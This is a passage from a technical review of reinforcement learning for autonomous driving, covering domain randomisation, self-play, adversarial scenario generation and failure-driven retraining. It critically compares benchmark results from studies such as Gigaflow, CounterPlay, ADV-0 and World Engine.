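The strongest evidence for a layered design comes from a test on a different kind of road. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) couples a reinforcement learning policy with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of driving using a model of how the vehicle moves. The policy was trained only at an intersection, then tested on highway merging without retraining. At the hardest level, the two methods that used model predictive control succeeded in 83.3% to 87.8% of episodes, which the paper attributes mainly to that control. However, the ranking of the methods reversed at that level, so the result does not show that adding a learned policy helps on an unfamiliar road.

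Hierarchy seems to shift the weakness to the high-level decisions more than it removes it. A hand-written low level can steer along a new road without having trained on it, as long as its model of the vehicle is right, but deciding when to merge or turn still depends on training. De Cooman and Suykens made the fairest comparison, because they gave agents with and without a hierarchy the same safety condition. In unfamiliar, denser traffic, their hybrid agent had no clear advantage over the continuous one, and the agents that relied entirely on options seemed to do worse. Restricting an agent to fixed manoeuvres may therefore hurt when the situation calls for finer control.

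Hierarchical agents also benefit from broader training. When Abdelhamid and colleagues added easier cases and 300 recorded scenes to their three generated types, the success rate rose from 54% to 75% on cut-outs and also improved in the other three tests. The manoeuvres, the pilot and the shield did not change, so the improvement came from the high-level policy's broader training.

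## Training on more varied roads, vehicles and driving styles

The most direct remedy for a narrow training distribution is to widen it. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new conditions ξ for every episode, such as the shape of the road, the car's response to steering and the recklessness of other drivers. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[ J_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where J_ξ(π) is the expected return under conditions ξ and p(ξ) is a distribution that the designers choose. This resembles the average over possible worlds that Ghosh and colleagues used to define the best policy. But their average covers every world consistent with the training evidence, while p(ξ) covers only what somebody decided to vary.

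### How Gigaflow varies its training

Gigaflow, the self-play system that scored far above the Tartu policies in CARLA, relies heavily on this idea. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) stretched, sheared and mirrored eight CARLA maps, which together have 136 km of road, to make 128 variants. Mirroring also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, which start at random positions and head for random destinations.

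One network controls all the road users. The simulator gives each a random length between 0.8 and 7 metres and a random width of up to 3 metres, so the network is trained on sizes from a pedestrian to a small lorry. The simulator also multiplies each vehicle's response to throttle and steering by factors between 0.8 and 1.25. The network receives these factors and the vehicle's size as inputs.

The simulator changes traffic lights at random intervals. It removes a fifth of the individual lights and a fifth of the groups at junctions, and switches off every light in a fifth of episodes. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy learns from encounters with these erratic agents but does not train on their driving.

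Cusumano-Towner and colleagues deliberately limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, because a policy that discounts future rewards has less incentive to sit through a long wait. With their discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, a 10-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3%, while a one-minute wait reduces it by 18%. If red lights lasted a minute in training, an agent might get more reward by running them, even with a heavy penalty for doing so. The policy trained on short red lights still waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks, so a wider training range isn't always better.

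### Drivers whose style the policy cannot see

The simulator also draws a separate set of reward weights for each agent. The fixed part of the collision penalty ranges from 0 to 3, and the penalty for crossing a stop line on red ranges from 0 to 1. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. As in the Tartu training, each agent receives its own weights as an input.

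The agents don't know each other's reward weights, destinations or accelerations. An agent that knew the others' collision penalties could turn left in front of every car with a heavy penalty and wait for the rest. That would work well in training but not on real roads, where this information isn't available. Without it, the policy has to choose one action for all the oncoming cars that look alike.

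In the earlier invented example of a left turn, the agent learned to turn because it had met only cars that yielded. If 5% of the cars in training don't yield and look the same as the others, the danger of turning lowers the agent's reward enough that waiting scores higher on average, so the agent learns to wait.

Gigaflow's network has no memory, so it cannot infer a driver's style from what the driver did a few seconds ago. It has to leave enough room for any driver who might be in that position at that speed. The temporarily blind drivers probably help it learn this because, like cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), they do not make room for someone cutting in from the side.

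### Skipping uneventful steps

To deal with the shortage of informative driving late in training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used advantage filtering. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. Before each update, the training program discards every step for which

|Â| < 0.01 · Ā_max,

where Â is the estimated advantage and Ā_max is a moving average of the largest advantage in each batch. If that average is 2, a step has to differ from the prediction by at least 0.02 to count.

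The filter removed about 80% of steps on average and over 90% early in training, which raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. It also seems to have improved the final policy. In shorter comparison runs, the policy trained without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on the LAV routes in CARLA and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

This fits Liu and Feng's argument that normal driving mostly adds noise. But the filter works only on steps the simulator has already produced, so it makes rare events easier to learn from without making them more frequent.

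### What the benchmarks found

The full training run covered a trillion steps, equal to 1.6 billion km and about 9,500 years of driving. It took less than ten days on eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that the computing cost under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total. They then tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it further.

| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best earlier system compared |
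|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, three sets of routes | Average driving score | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, Val14 | Closed-loop score | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Collisions (% of scenarios) | 0.43 | 4.59 |
| Waymax | Left the road (% of scenarios) | 0.43 | 1.11 |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence of generalisation to new roads than the CARLA results, because the policy had trained on variants of CARLA's maps. The Waymax comparison with earlier systems is not quite fair, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues corrected the simulator's IDM cars but took the earlier systems' figures from a previous publication. Different traffic may therefore explain part of the gap in results.

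The paper describes the Waymax and nuPlan tests as driving among human drivers, but versions of IDM controlled the other cars in both. The other cars in CARLA also followed rules. These results are therefore much stronger evidence about performance on unfamiliar roads than among unfamiliar human drivers.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions in the 44,097 Waymax scenarios. They attributed 104 to IDM cars acting in ways the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into its car. Another 78 scenarios began with a collision already under way, usually with a pedestrian. They judged the remaining five collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, there were 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they found none of them avoidable. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from recorded pedestrians walking into the car, and two from other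 vehicles running red lights.

The researchers were judging their own policy, and the label "unavoidable" could be disputed, although they published videos of every case. Many of the collisions were clearly artefacts, because even a car that followed the recorded human path collided in 0.61% of Waymax scenarios, more often than the policy did.

The policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents in traffic made up of copies of itself, but this figure is a poor guide to its safety in other traffic. It had five avoidable collisions in the Waymax scenarios, which lasted eight seconds each and about 98 hours in total. That is about one collision every 20 hours. The other drivers were not the only difference between the two tests. The Waymax scenarios contain an unusual share of difficult encounters, while every car in the self-play test was set to drive carefully and perceived vehicles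 as slightly larger than they were. Even with these differences, a gap of several thousand times is too large to dismiss.

### The dispute over scale

These results seem to contradict those of Distelzweig and colleagues, whose self-play policy still collided about ten times as often among IDM cars as among its own copies after 100 billion training steps. But Gigaflow's policy trained for ten times as many steps and, because each step was longer, about 30 times as many years of driving. It also practised among drivers with varied rewards, while Distelzweig and colleagues gave all their training partners the same reward.

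Their experiment is the better test of scale alone, since it changed only the amount of practice. More practice did not help, though it might still help among more varied drivers. Gigaflow's policy could merge reliably at a bottleneck after 100 billion steps, but it needed up to a trillion to handle three streams of traffic merging at a road closure. However, the other drivers in those tests were copies of the policy, so the tests measured skill among familiar drivers.

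Varied rewards alone are not enough either, since the Tartu policies had them and still relied too much on cooperation. But those policies had much smaller networks than Gigaflow's and less than a tenth as many years of practice. The most likely explanation is that more practice helps if it keeps presenting new behaviour, and that a wider range of behaviour takes more practice to learn. Testing this would require training policies with and without varied rewards for the same length of time, then placing both among the same unfamiliar drivers.

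Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on roads in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They varied the number of Waymo scenes that supplied the roads and starting positions for self-play. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, so policies with fewer scenes repeated them more often. The table shows how often the policies caused a collision in 200 difficult new scenes.

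| Training scenes | At-fault collisions among IDM cars (%) | At-fault collisions in log replay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8 | 46.2 |
| 100 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Training on more scenes improved the policies greatly up to 10,000 scenes, but adding more after that didn't help. One reason may be that the policies still trained only with copies of themselves.

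*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, raises the question of whether self-play is needed. The team's reinforcement learning policy normally controls one car in training. Most of the other cars follow IDM, a few brake suddenly, and pedestrians replay their recorded movements. A self-play version, in which the policy also drives some of the other cars, did only slightly better on the nuPlan benchmark. The team attributes this to nuPlan's IDM traffic, which doesn't reward more natural interaction, and uses the self-play version for real-world deployment.

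The explanation is plausible because a policy trained among IDM cars encounters the same kind of driver in nuPlan. It also makes a high nuPlan score weaker evidence that self-play helps. The single-car version, which didn't use self-play, averaged 93.0 over three sets of nuPlan scenes, each run with both reactive and replayed traffic. Gigaflow's 93.8 on one of those sets is still impressive because its policy had never trained on nuPlan's roads or with IDM cars.

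### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues object to the amount of work that went into Gigaflow, which needed nine reward terms as well as its randomisation. Their alternative, spiced self-play, uses a small amount of human driving data and a simple reward. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

Such a reward does not specify many driving conventions. Cars that always pass each other on the left can be as safe as cars that always pass on the right, if all cars do the same. Self-play can produce either convention, and a policy is dangerous if it learns a different one from the human drivers around it.

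The researchers first trained a network, the anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of human driving from 200 Waymo scenes. It was a poor driver, reaching its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of new scenes with replayed traffic. They then froze it and trained a new policy by self-play, minimising

L = L_PPO + λ · E[ Σₐ τ(a | o) ln( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ) ],

where L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, τ(a | o) is the probability that the anchor takes action a given observation o, π(a | o) is the policy's probability, and λ is 0.075. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and large when the policy neglects an action that the anchor favours.

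Suppose the anchor waits at a junction with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes. A policy that waits with probability 0.7 has a divergence of 0.03, while one that waits with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 1.36. The policy can still depart from the anchor where this earns enough reward, so it can become a much better driver.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new Waymo scenes with replayed human traffic. Policies trained by self-play without human data caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes. The rate was 0.7% with 30 minutes of human driving data and 0.6% with three hours. The best imitation model they compared, trained on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The anchored policies took 6.4 seconds on average to finish an episode, compared with 3.8 seconds for self-play without human data. With anchoring, the share of collisions that changed the car's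 velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

However, with 30 minutes of data the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. The share of scenes it completed without crashing or leaving the road barely changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. Fewer and gentler crashes are still worthwhile, but the anchor did not make the policy more reliable overall.

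The benefit was also smaller when the other cars drove less like people. In the 200 difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate in log replay fell from 4.9% without human data to 2.8% with three hours of it. Among IDM cars, it fell only from 3.8% to 3.6%, although with 30 minutes and 30 hours of data it fell to 2.8% and 2.2%. The policy learns from an anchor how people in the recordings drive, which is less useful when the other cars drive differently.

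The same study shows that policies trained without self-play can also do worse with unfamiliar partners. Policies trained directly against replayed human traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes in such traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes among copies of themselves. These rates aren't comparable with the much higher log-replay rate that Distelzweig and colleagues reported, because Cornelisse and colleagues blame the agent only if the other vehicle was in front of it and the agent was moving towards that vehicle, which leaves out many side impacts.

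### Training on the map of the new city

When developers know where a car will drive next, they can train it in a simulation of that place. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) introduced NOMAD, a method that needs a map of the new city but no recordings of people driving there. They first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenes from nuPlan. Then they placed simulated cars at random on maps of Singapore, using rough figures for speed and traffic density, and continued training the policy by self-play for a billion steps. A KL penalty kept the policy close to its Boston driving style.

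The original policy reached its goal in 42% of test scenes in Singapore. After training on the maps, the best versions reached it in 87–94%, depending on how closely they kept to human driving. A policy trained to imitate human driving in 3,200 Singapore scenes reached it in 55%. The table shows the improvement by type of failure.

| Result in Singapore | Boston policy (%) | After NOMAD (%) |
|---|---|---|
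| Did not reach its goal | 57.7 | 7.7 |
| Of these: left the road | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| Of these: had a collision | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Of these: only ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 |

The last three rows can add up to more than the first because some failures involved both a collision and leaving the road. A car that hit something but still reached its goal counts as a success, so the table does not give the full collision rate.

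The original Boston policy's failures in Singapore were evidently due mainly to something about the roads or traffic other than driving on the left. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore maps so that traffic drove on the right, the policy's success rate rose by less than two percentage points, to 44%. Extra self-play on Boston's roads also improved performance in Singapore, but much less than self-play on Singapore's own roads.

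Gigaflow's policy, by contrast, did well on nuPlan's roads without having trained on them. This doesn't contradict the Boston result, because the Boston policy had a thousandth as many self-play steps and no distorted or mirrored maps. NOMAD trains the policy on maps of the new city before the car drives there, so it doesn't produce a policy that copes with unfamiliar roads in general. Its Singapore test scenes came from the same district as the training maps.

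The method helps less with unfamiliar drivers. In the main tests, the trained policy controlled all the moving vehicles. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving, the success rate fell but stayed far above that of the original policy. Wang and colleagues also paired policies from separate training runs and found almost no loss in performance, but all those policies had started from the same Boston policy and stayed close to it. They acknowledge that a map cannot convey local driving customs.

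### What randomisation leaves out

Randomisation works best for differences that designers can describe with a few numbers or on/off settings. Gigaflow's choices cover part of each of the five kinds of new situation.

| Kind of change | What Gigaflow varied | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout and side of the road | Stretched, sheared and mirrored maps | Real road networks |
| Obstacles | Stationary vehicles | Roadworks and groups of crashed cars |
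| Other road users | Reward weights, inattention, sudden braking | Gestures and local customs |
| Vehicle and sensors | Size, throttle, steering, missing map points | Skidding |
| Rules and signals | Timing and absence of traffic lights | A police officer directing traffic |

Training on a wide range of values may not be enough, for example when a car skids. A policy that has practised with steering factors between 0.8 and 1.25 can probably handle a car that turns a little less than expected. But in Gigaflow's simulator, the car always follows the curve that its front wheels set. On ice, a real car may continue almost straight ahead whatever the driver does, and no steering factor in that range reproduces this.

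A policy also can't respond to something its input doesn't represent. The input to Gigaflow's policy would represent an officer waving traffic through a red light only as a small object in the road. Training with more officers would not help unless the input described their signals.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built to include several things that Gigaflow left out. It uses real maps from Waymo and nuPlan as well as CARLA's, and adds roadworks, crashed vehicles, parked cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Pedestrians, cars and lorries each have their own motion model, and the lorry model includes the sideways forces on the tyres. Wu and colleagues report that one policy outscored earlier methods on both the routine Val14 scenes and the difficult hand-made scenes of interPlan. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy had scored only about 42 on interPlan.

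This is good evidence that filling known gaps helps. But interPlan tests situations such as roadworks and crashed vehicles, which Wu and colleagues had deliberately put into training. The result is weaker evidence about hazards missing from both the simulator and the benchmark.

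## Finding failures and training on them

Even with varied scenarios, a policy learns little from most of its practice late in training. Developers can instead concentrate training on the scenarios where it still fails. They usually find these scenarios, check that a better driver could have succeeded in them, retrain the policy on them, test whether it has lost any skills, and repeat the process. The failures can come from the policy's own practice, an opponent trained to cause them, or recordings of real driving.

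### Retrying a failed drive in another style

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this loop to a self-play policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps. Because the policy was reward-conditioned, CounterPlay could retry each failure in more cautious or more aggressive styles.

Suppose a car waits to turn left, never goes, and runs out of time. Retrying from the last moment is useless, because the decision that mattered came earlier. The simulator therefore stores its full state every half second, along with the value function's estimate of the car's future reward. CounterPlay looks back up to six seconds and computes a threshold,

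V_thr = V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f),

where V_max is the highest estimate in that period, V_f is the estimate at the failure, and ρ is 0.5. The retry starts from the latest stored state whose estimate reaches the threshold. If the estimate peaked at 0.8 and ended at 0.2, the threshold is 0.5.

The simulator runs the drive six times from that state. One run repeats the original style, and the other five use cautious, normal and aggressive styles and two in between. The goal and deadline don't change, and the other vehicles react to the car. All six runs use the same random numbers to pick actions, which makes it less likely that a retry succeeds through luck alone.

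A retry is acceptable only if the car reaches its goal in time without colliding or leaving the road. It must also not make any other vehicle crash or leave the road, or do so earlier than in the repeat of the original drive. Without this condition, the policy could learn to force its way through and leave others to crash. CounterPlay takes the best acceptable retry and runs it again with fresh random numbers. In training, 41% of searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those retries succeeded the second time.

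The last step is distillation, which teaches the policy to reproduce the successful behaviour in the style it will normally use. Training reduces the KL divergence between the frozen policy in the successful style and the policy being trained in its normal style. For example, if an aggressive retry entered the junction with probability 0.9, training moves the normal style's probability of entering towards 0.9 in that situation. Ordinary self-play continues alongside distillation, which helps preserve existing skills.

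### Mostly a cure for timeouts

Wei and colleagues trained CounterPlay for a billion further steps, 1% of the original training, and compared it with a policy that continued self-play for as long. They tested both on BehaviorBench, which varies the other drivers. The table shows how many points higher CounterPlay scored.

| Other traffic | Gain on Interactive1k | Gain on Random1k |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 10.0 | 4.1 |
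| IDM | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| SMART | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Self-play PPO policy | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Aggressive | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Normal | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Cautious | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Mixed styles | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Mean | 7.9 | 7.7 |

Continued self-play had raised the mean score on Interactive1k only from 58.5 to 58.7. Wei and colleagues take the large gains in log replay, IDM and SMART traffic as a sign that CounterPlay handles unfamiliar drivers better. The Random1k results weaken that argument, because the gain in log replay there was the smallest of the eight. Still, the policy improved in every kind of traffic after training only with copies of itself.

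Most of the improvement came from completing runs that had timed out. On Interactive1k, the starting policy succeeded in 68.4% of runs, ran out of time in 23.1% and caused a collision in 3.8%. CounterPlay completed 45.9% of the runs that had timed out, while continued self-play completed 4.9% of them. CounterPlay also failed in 4.9% of the runs that had previously succeeded. Per 100 runs, it gained about 11 successes from timeouts and 3 from other failures, and lost about 3.

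The effect on safety was smaller. At-fault collisions fell from 3.75% to 2.57%, but continued self-play reduced them to 2.17%. Bolder driving alone also raised the score. With no extra training, the starting policy scored 69.9 in its aggressive style, compared with 66.6 for CounterPlay in the normal style, but it caused collisions in 4.4% of runs. CounterPlay in the aggressive style scored 73.6 and caused collisions in 1.9% of runs, so it did improve the trade-off between progress and safety.

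Changing the style seems to be essential, since the score was only 59.8 when the retries kept the original style. The method therefore can't repair a failure that none of its five styles avoids.

### Training against an adversary

CounterPlay waits for failures to happen in self-play. Adversarial training trains a second model, the attacker, to cause them. The usual formulation is a min-max problem,

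max over π of min over ψ of J(π, P_ψ),

where P_ψ describes how the world responds when an attacker with parameters ψ controls another vehicle. The attacker looks for the behaviour that gives the policy π the lowest expected return J, and the policy looks for driving that does well even then.

An unrestricted attacker could simply ram the agent's car. ADV-0, a method introduced in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), discourages this by starting from a model of ordinary traffic. The ideal attacker chooses a trajectory Y with probability

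P*(Y) = P_prior(Y) · exp(−J(π, Y)/τ) / Z,

where P_prior(Y) is how likely the trajectory is in ordinary traffic, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the attacker favours harm.

Suppose the next car stays in its lane 99% of the time, which gives the agent a return of 5, and cuts in 1% of the time, which gives the agent 0. The attacker cuts in 60% of the time with τ = 1, but only about 3% of the time with τ = 5. As τ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

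ADV-0 samples possible trajectories from the traffic model and estimates the harm of each by comparing it with the agent's recent paths through the same scene. It then pairs the trajectories and trains the traffic model to make the more harmful one in each pair more likely. The traffic model and the agent take turns learning, so the attacks change as the agent's weaknesses change. Because the traffic model is trained to lower the agent's whole reward, it also learns to make the agent stall or leave the road.

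The researchers trained agents in MetaDrive on Waymo scenes, using six reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives the average crash rate (%) against several kinds of traffic. CAT and SAGE are earlier methods of generating attacks.

| Trained against | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Simple heuristic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
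| Simple heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

Agents trained with ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every test, including against attackers they had not faced in training. But they still crashed in about one in six scenes with recorded traffic.

The researchers also tested agents in real Waymo scenes selected for very close encounters, hard braking or unusual paths. With traffic that reacted to them, agents trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for agents trained on recorded traffic. This result is more convincing than the tests against artificial attackers, because no attacker designed these scenes.

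*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also proves a lower bound on performance in real traffic:

J(π, P_real) ≥ J(π, P_ψ) − [√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)] · √E[KL],

where V_max is the largest possible value and KL measures how far the attacker has moved from the ordinary traffic model. With γ = 0.99, the factor in square brackets is about 140 times V_max. The penalty therefore exceeds the whole range of possible returns unless the expected KL divergence is below about 0.00005. An attacker that close to ordinary traffic would hardly be an attacker, so the evidence for ADV-0 is its test results, not the bound.

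### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A driving agent learns little from adversarial training on crashes that nobody could have avoided. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to generate scenes where a crash is physically avoidable but the agent's policy still fails.

Their attacker receives two signals, a learned estimate of how close the policy is to a collision and a score calculated from stopping distances. For example, two cars approaching each other at 15 m/s, each able to brake at 7.5 m/s², need 15 metres each to stop. If the gap is less than 30 metres, braking alone can't prevent a crash, and the score then depends on whether there is time to swerve. When the score drops below a set threshold, or is about to, training pushes the attacker to make the scene survivable again. Otherwise, training pushes it to make the scene more dangerous.

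Results from other driving systems give some direct evidence that the scenes are survivable. In 100 left-turn scenes, a PPO agent crashed in 88%, but CARLA's built-in autopilot crashed in only 11% and TransFuser in 16%. However, the stopping-distance score assumes that drivers react instantly, so a scene can pass that test and still leave a real car too little time to stop.

Ruan and colleagues then retrained an SAC agent separately on each of eight types of scenario, such as a car running a red light. They used eight routes for training and two others for testing. The average collision rate fell from 85% to 7%. It was 13% after training on scenes from ChatScene, an earlier generator, though ChatScene's scenes gave better results in the two scenario types with an obstacle in the road.

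These gains are less impressive than they look, because the agent's input has only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate, and whether a vehicle is in front. It can't detect a car approaching from the side, yet after retraining it avoided every collision in the red-light tests. It may have learned a speed that happens to work in that type of scenario. Testing each retrained agent on the other seven types would show whether it had learned anything more general, but Ruan and colleagues didn't report such a test.

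### Rebuilding failures from real driving

Another way to keep scenes realistic is to build them from recordings. *World Engine* (2026) does this for a planner trained by imitation to drive from camera images. The researchers ran the planner through about 50,000 nuPlan scenes and found 5,340 in which its planned path hit something or left the road. They rebuilt these scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs fitted to the camera and lidar recordings. The simulator can then render what the cameras would see from a new position and move other vehicles separately.

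A second model, trained on recorded traffic, generates new behaviour for those vehicles, so one recorded cut-in can become hundreds of variations. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the planner further on a mix of these simulated scenes and ordinary recordings. A KL penalty keeps the planner close to its original driving.

The table gives results for 288 rare test scenes, each lasting four seconds. Success means avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and progress is a score out of 100.

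| Extra training | Success (%) | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 |
| Interactive rare scenes, without generated behaviour | 78.0 | 56.7 |
| Full system | 88.9 | 47.7 |

Neither more practice on ordinary driving nor reinforcement learning on the rare recordings alone helped in rare scenes. The full system did better than a planner trained on twice as many recordings. The researchers estimate that matching it would take at least ten times as much data, but they got that figure by extending a trend well beyond the amounts they tested.

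They also applied the method to a development version of Huawei's driving system, which is in more than a million vehicles. The starting model had been trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, retraining reduced collisions with cars cutting in by 45.5%, collisions at intersections by 24.1%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. Across nearly 11,000 common scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%.

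The road test is much weaker evidence. One test vehicle drove about 200 km in Shanghai without an intervention, while the original model needed one. A system that needs an intervention every 200 km on average would still drive 200 km without one about 37% of the time. The researchers report no results from customers' cars.

The rebuilt scenes are also only as realistic as the models that generate them. Images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and the generated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than the cars. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that almost every recorded encounter ended safely, so models trained on recordings have few examples of how an encounter becomes a crash.

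Interventions by safety drivers, known as disengagements, are another source of real failures. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from each disengagement to find its cause. It uses a model trained on the policy's past experience to predict where each road user might be a second later. The method takes the cause to begin when a road user moves to a position with almost no probability under the model. If none does, the method discards the case as not the policy's fault. It correctly discarded 92.5% of 2,400 moments of normal driving, but it would also discard cases in which the policy drove badly among road users who were behaving normally.

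Zhou and colleagues rebuilt cases from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou in CARLA. In some training episodes the surprising road user repeats the recorded manoeuvre, and in others a behaviour model takes over. The researchers trained on about 5% of the cases and tested on all of them, with these results:

| Training method | Person rushing across: collided (%) | Person rushing across: got stuck (%) | Car cutting in: collided (%) | Car cutting in: got stuck (%) |
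|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replay of the cases | 45 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Cause chosen at random | 12 | 39 | 35 | 15 |
| DRARL | 0 | 18 | 6 | 13 |

### The risk of overcaution

Training on dangerous scenes can teach a policy to stop for everything. Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding the right cause prevents this, and DRARL's agents got stuck less often than those trained with a random cause. But agents trained by direct replay never got stuck, so DRARL still replaced some collisions with standstills.

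The synthetic replays in *World Engine* had a similar effect. They raised the success rate by more than 13 percentage points but cut progress by almost a third. A car that barely moves for four seconds can count as a success, so the success rate alone would not have shown the drop in progress. Practice in interactive scenes didn't reduce progress, perhaps because the planner could learn that other drivers sometimes make room.

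Training against attacks doesn't always make agents overcautious. Agents trained with ADV-0 completed 74% of their routes in recorded traffic, compared with 69% for agents trained on that traffic alone. They learned less when the attacks were very strong (τ close to zero), probably because the attacker overwhelmed them early in training, and attacks at τ = 5 were too mild to help much. In CounterPlay, restricting the retries to the cautious style reduced the share of goals reached from 79.0% to 66.5%. Overcaution therefore seems to depend on the training scenes and on which solutions the method rewards.

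### Repairing a policy without losing old skills

Retraining can also damage driving that was already safe. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, left the original policy unchanged and trained a second network to correct the policy's actions only in certain states.

They first define the feasible set, which contains every state from which the original policy would stay safe indefinitely. The recoverable set contains the states outside it from which some correction could bring the car safely back. The edited policy is

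π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) · δ(s),

where π is the original policy, δ is the learned correction, and the gate g is 1 in recoverable states and 0 elsewhere. Reinforcement learning trains δ to return the car to the feasible set as quickly as possible, after which the original policy takes over again.

Guan and Li tested this on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy had collided or left the road in 244 of them. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning that retrained the whole network on unsafe scenarios.

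| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios that stayed safe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Ordinary retraining | 111 of 244 | 871 of 1,464 | 726 |
| Edited policy | 117 of 244 | 1,451 of 1,464 | 140 |

Ordinary retraining repaired almost as many failures but tripled the number of unsafe scenarios. Editing reduced the total by 43%. Guan and Li give 48% because they leave out the 13 scenarios that became unsafe.

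The comparison mainly shows the danger of training only on failures. CounterPlay, which continued ordinary self-play, still succeeded in 95.1% of the Interactive1k runs that its starting policy had completed. World Engine's planner, which continued to train on ordinary recordings, improved in common scenes. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the corrections in small add-on modules and relies on the original policy when their uncertainty is high.

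Guan and Li also prove that the edited policy stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in the feasible or recoverable set. The proof assumes that the world is deterministic and that both sets are known exactly, but in practice neural networks estimate the sets from a limited number of simulated drives. The gate never opened in 17% of the scenarios that the original policy had failed. In an unfamiliar situation, a network could mistake a dangerous state for a safe one, and the correction would not start.

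Repeating the loop may be harder than running it once. World Engine's planner, a small network with 58 million parameters, tended to become unstable after several rounds of retraining. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most methods still retrain only once, on a fixed dataset.

### Kinds of failure that the search missed

Most of these experiments tested policies on new examples of problems they had practised. Ruan and colleagues tested on routes left out of training, but with types of scenario that the training had included. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the same two kinds of disengagement. World Engine's rare test scenes were new, but the researchers chose them in much the same way as the training scenes, because they were likely to make the planner fail.

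The best evidence that this training helps more widely comes from tests with unfamiliar drivers. CounterPlay found its failures among copies of its starting policy and tested the trained agent in eight kinds of traffic. The starting policy drove the other cars in four of them, in different styles. Scores also rose in the other four, which used IDM, SMART, log replay and a separately trained PPO policy. ADV-0's agents did better against attackers they had not met and in rare recorded scenes. In both studies, though, the car still had to deal with other road users on ordinary Waymo roads, much as in training. When Abdelhamid and colleagues trained agents on one type of dangerous highway scenario, the agents improved only partly on the others.

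None of the studies searched for failures of one kind and then tested the policy on something as different as a blocked road or an icy surface. *World Engine* acknowledges that its search can't discover types of failure that never appear in the recordings. CounterPlay and ADV-0 can create new encounters, but only from the roads, vehicles and behaviour their simulators contain. Training on found failures therefore probably helps a policy handle new drivers and new examples of familiar problems, but there is little reason yet to expect it to help with hazards the search could not produce.

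## Learning under explicit safety constraints

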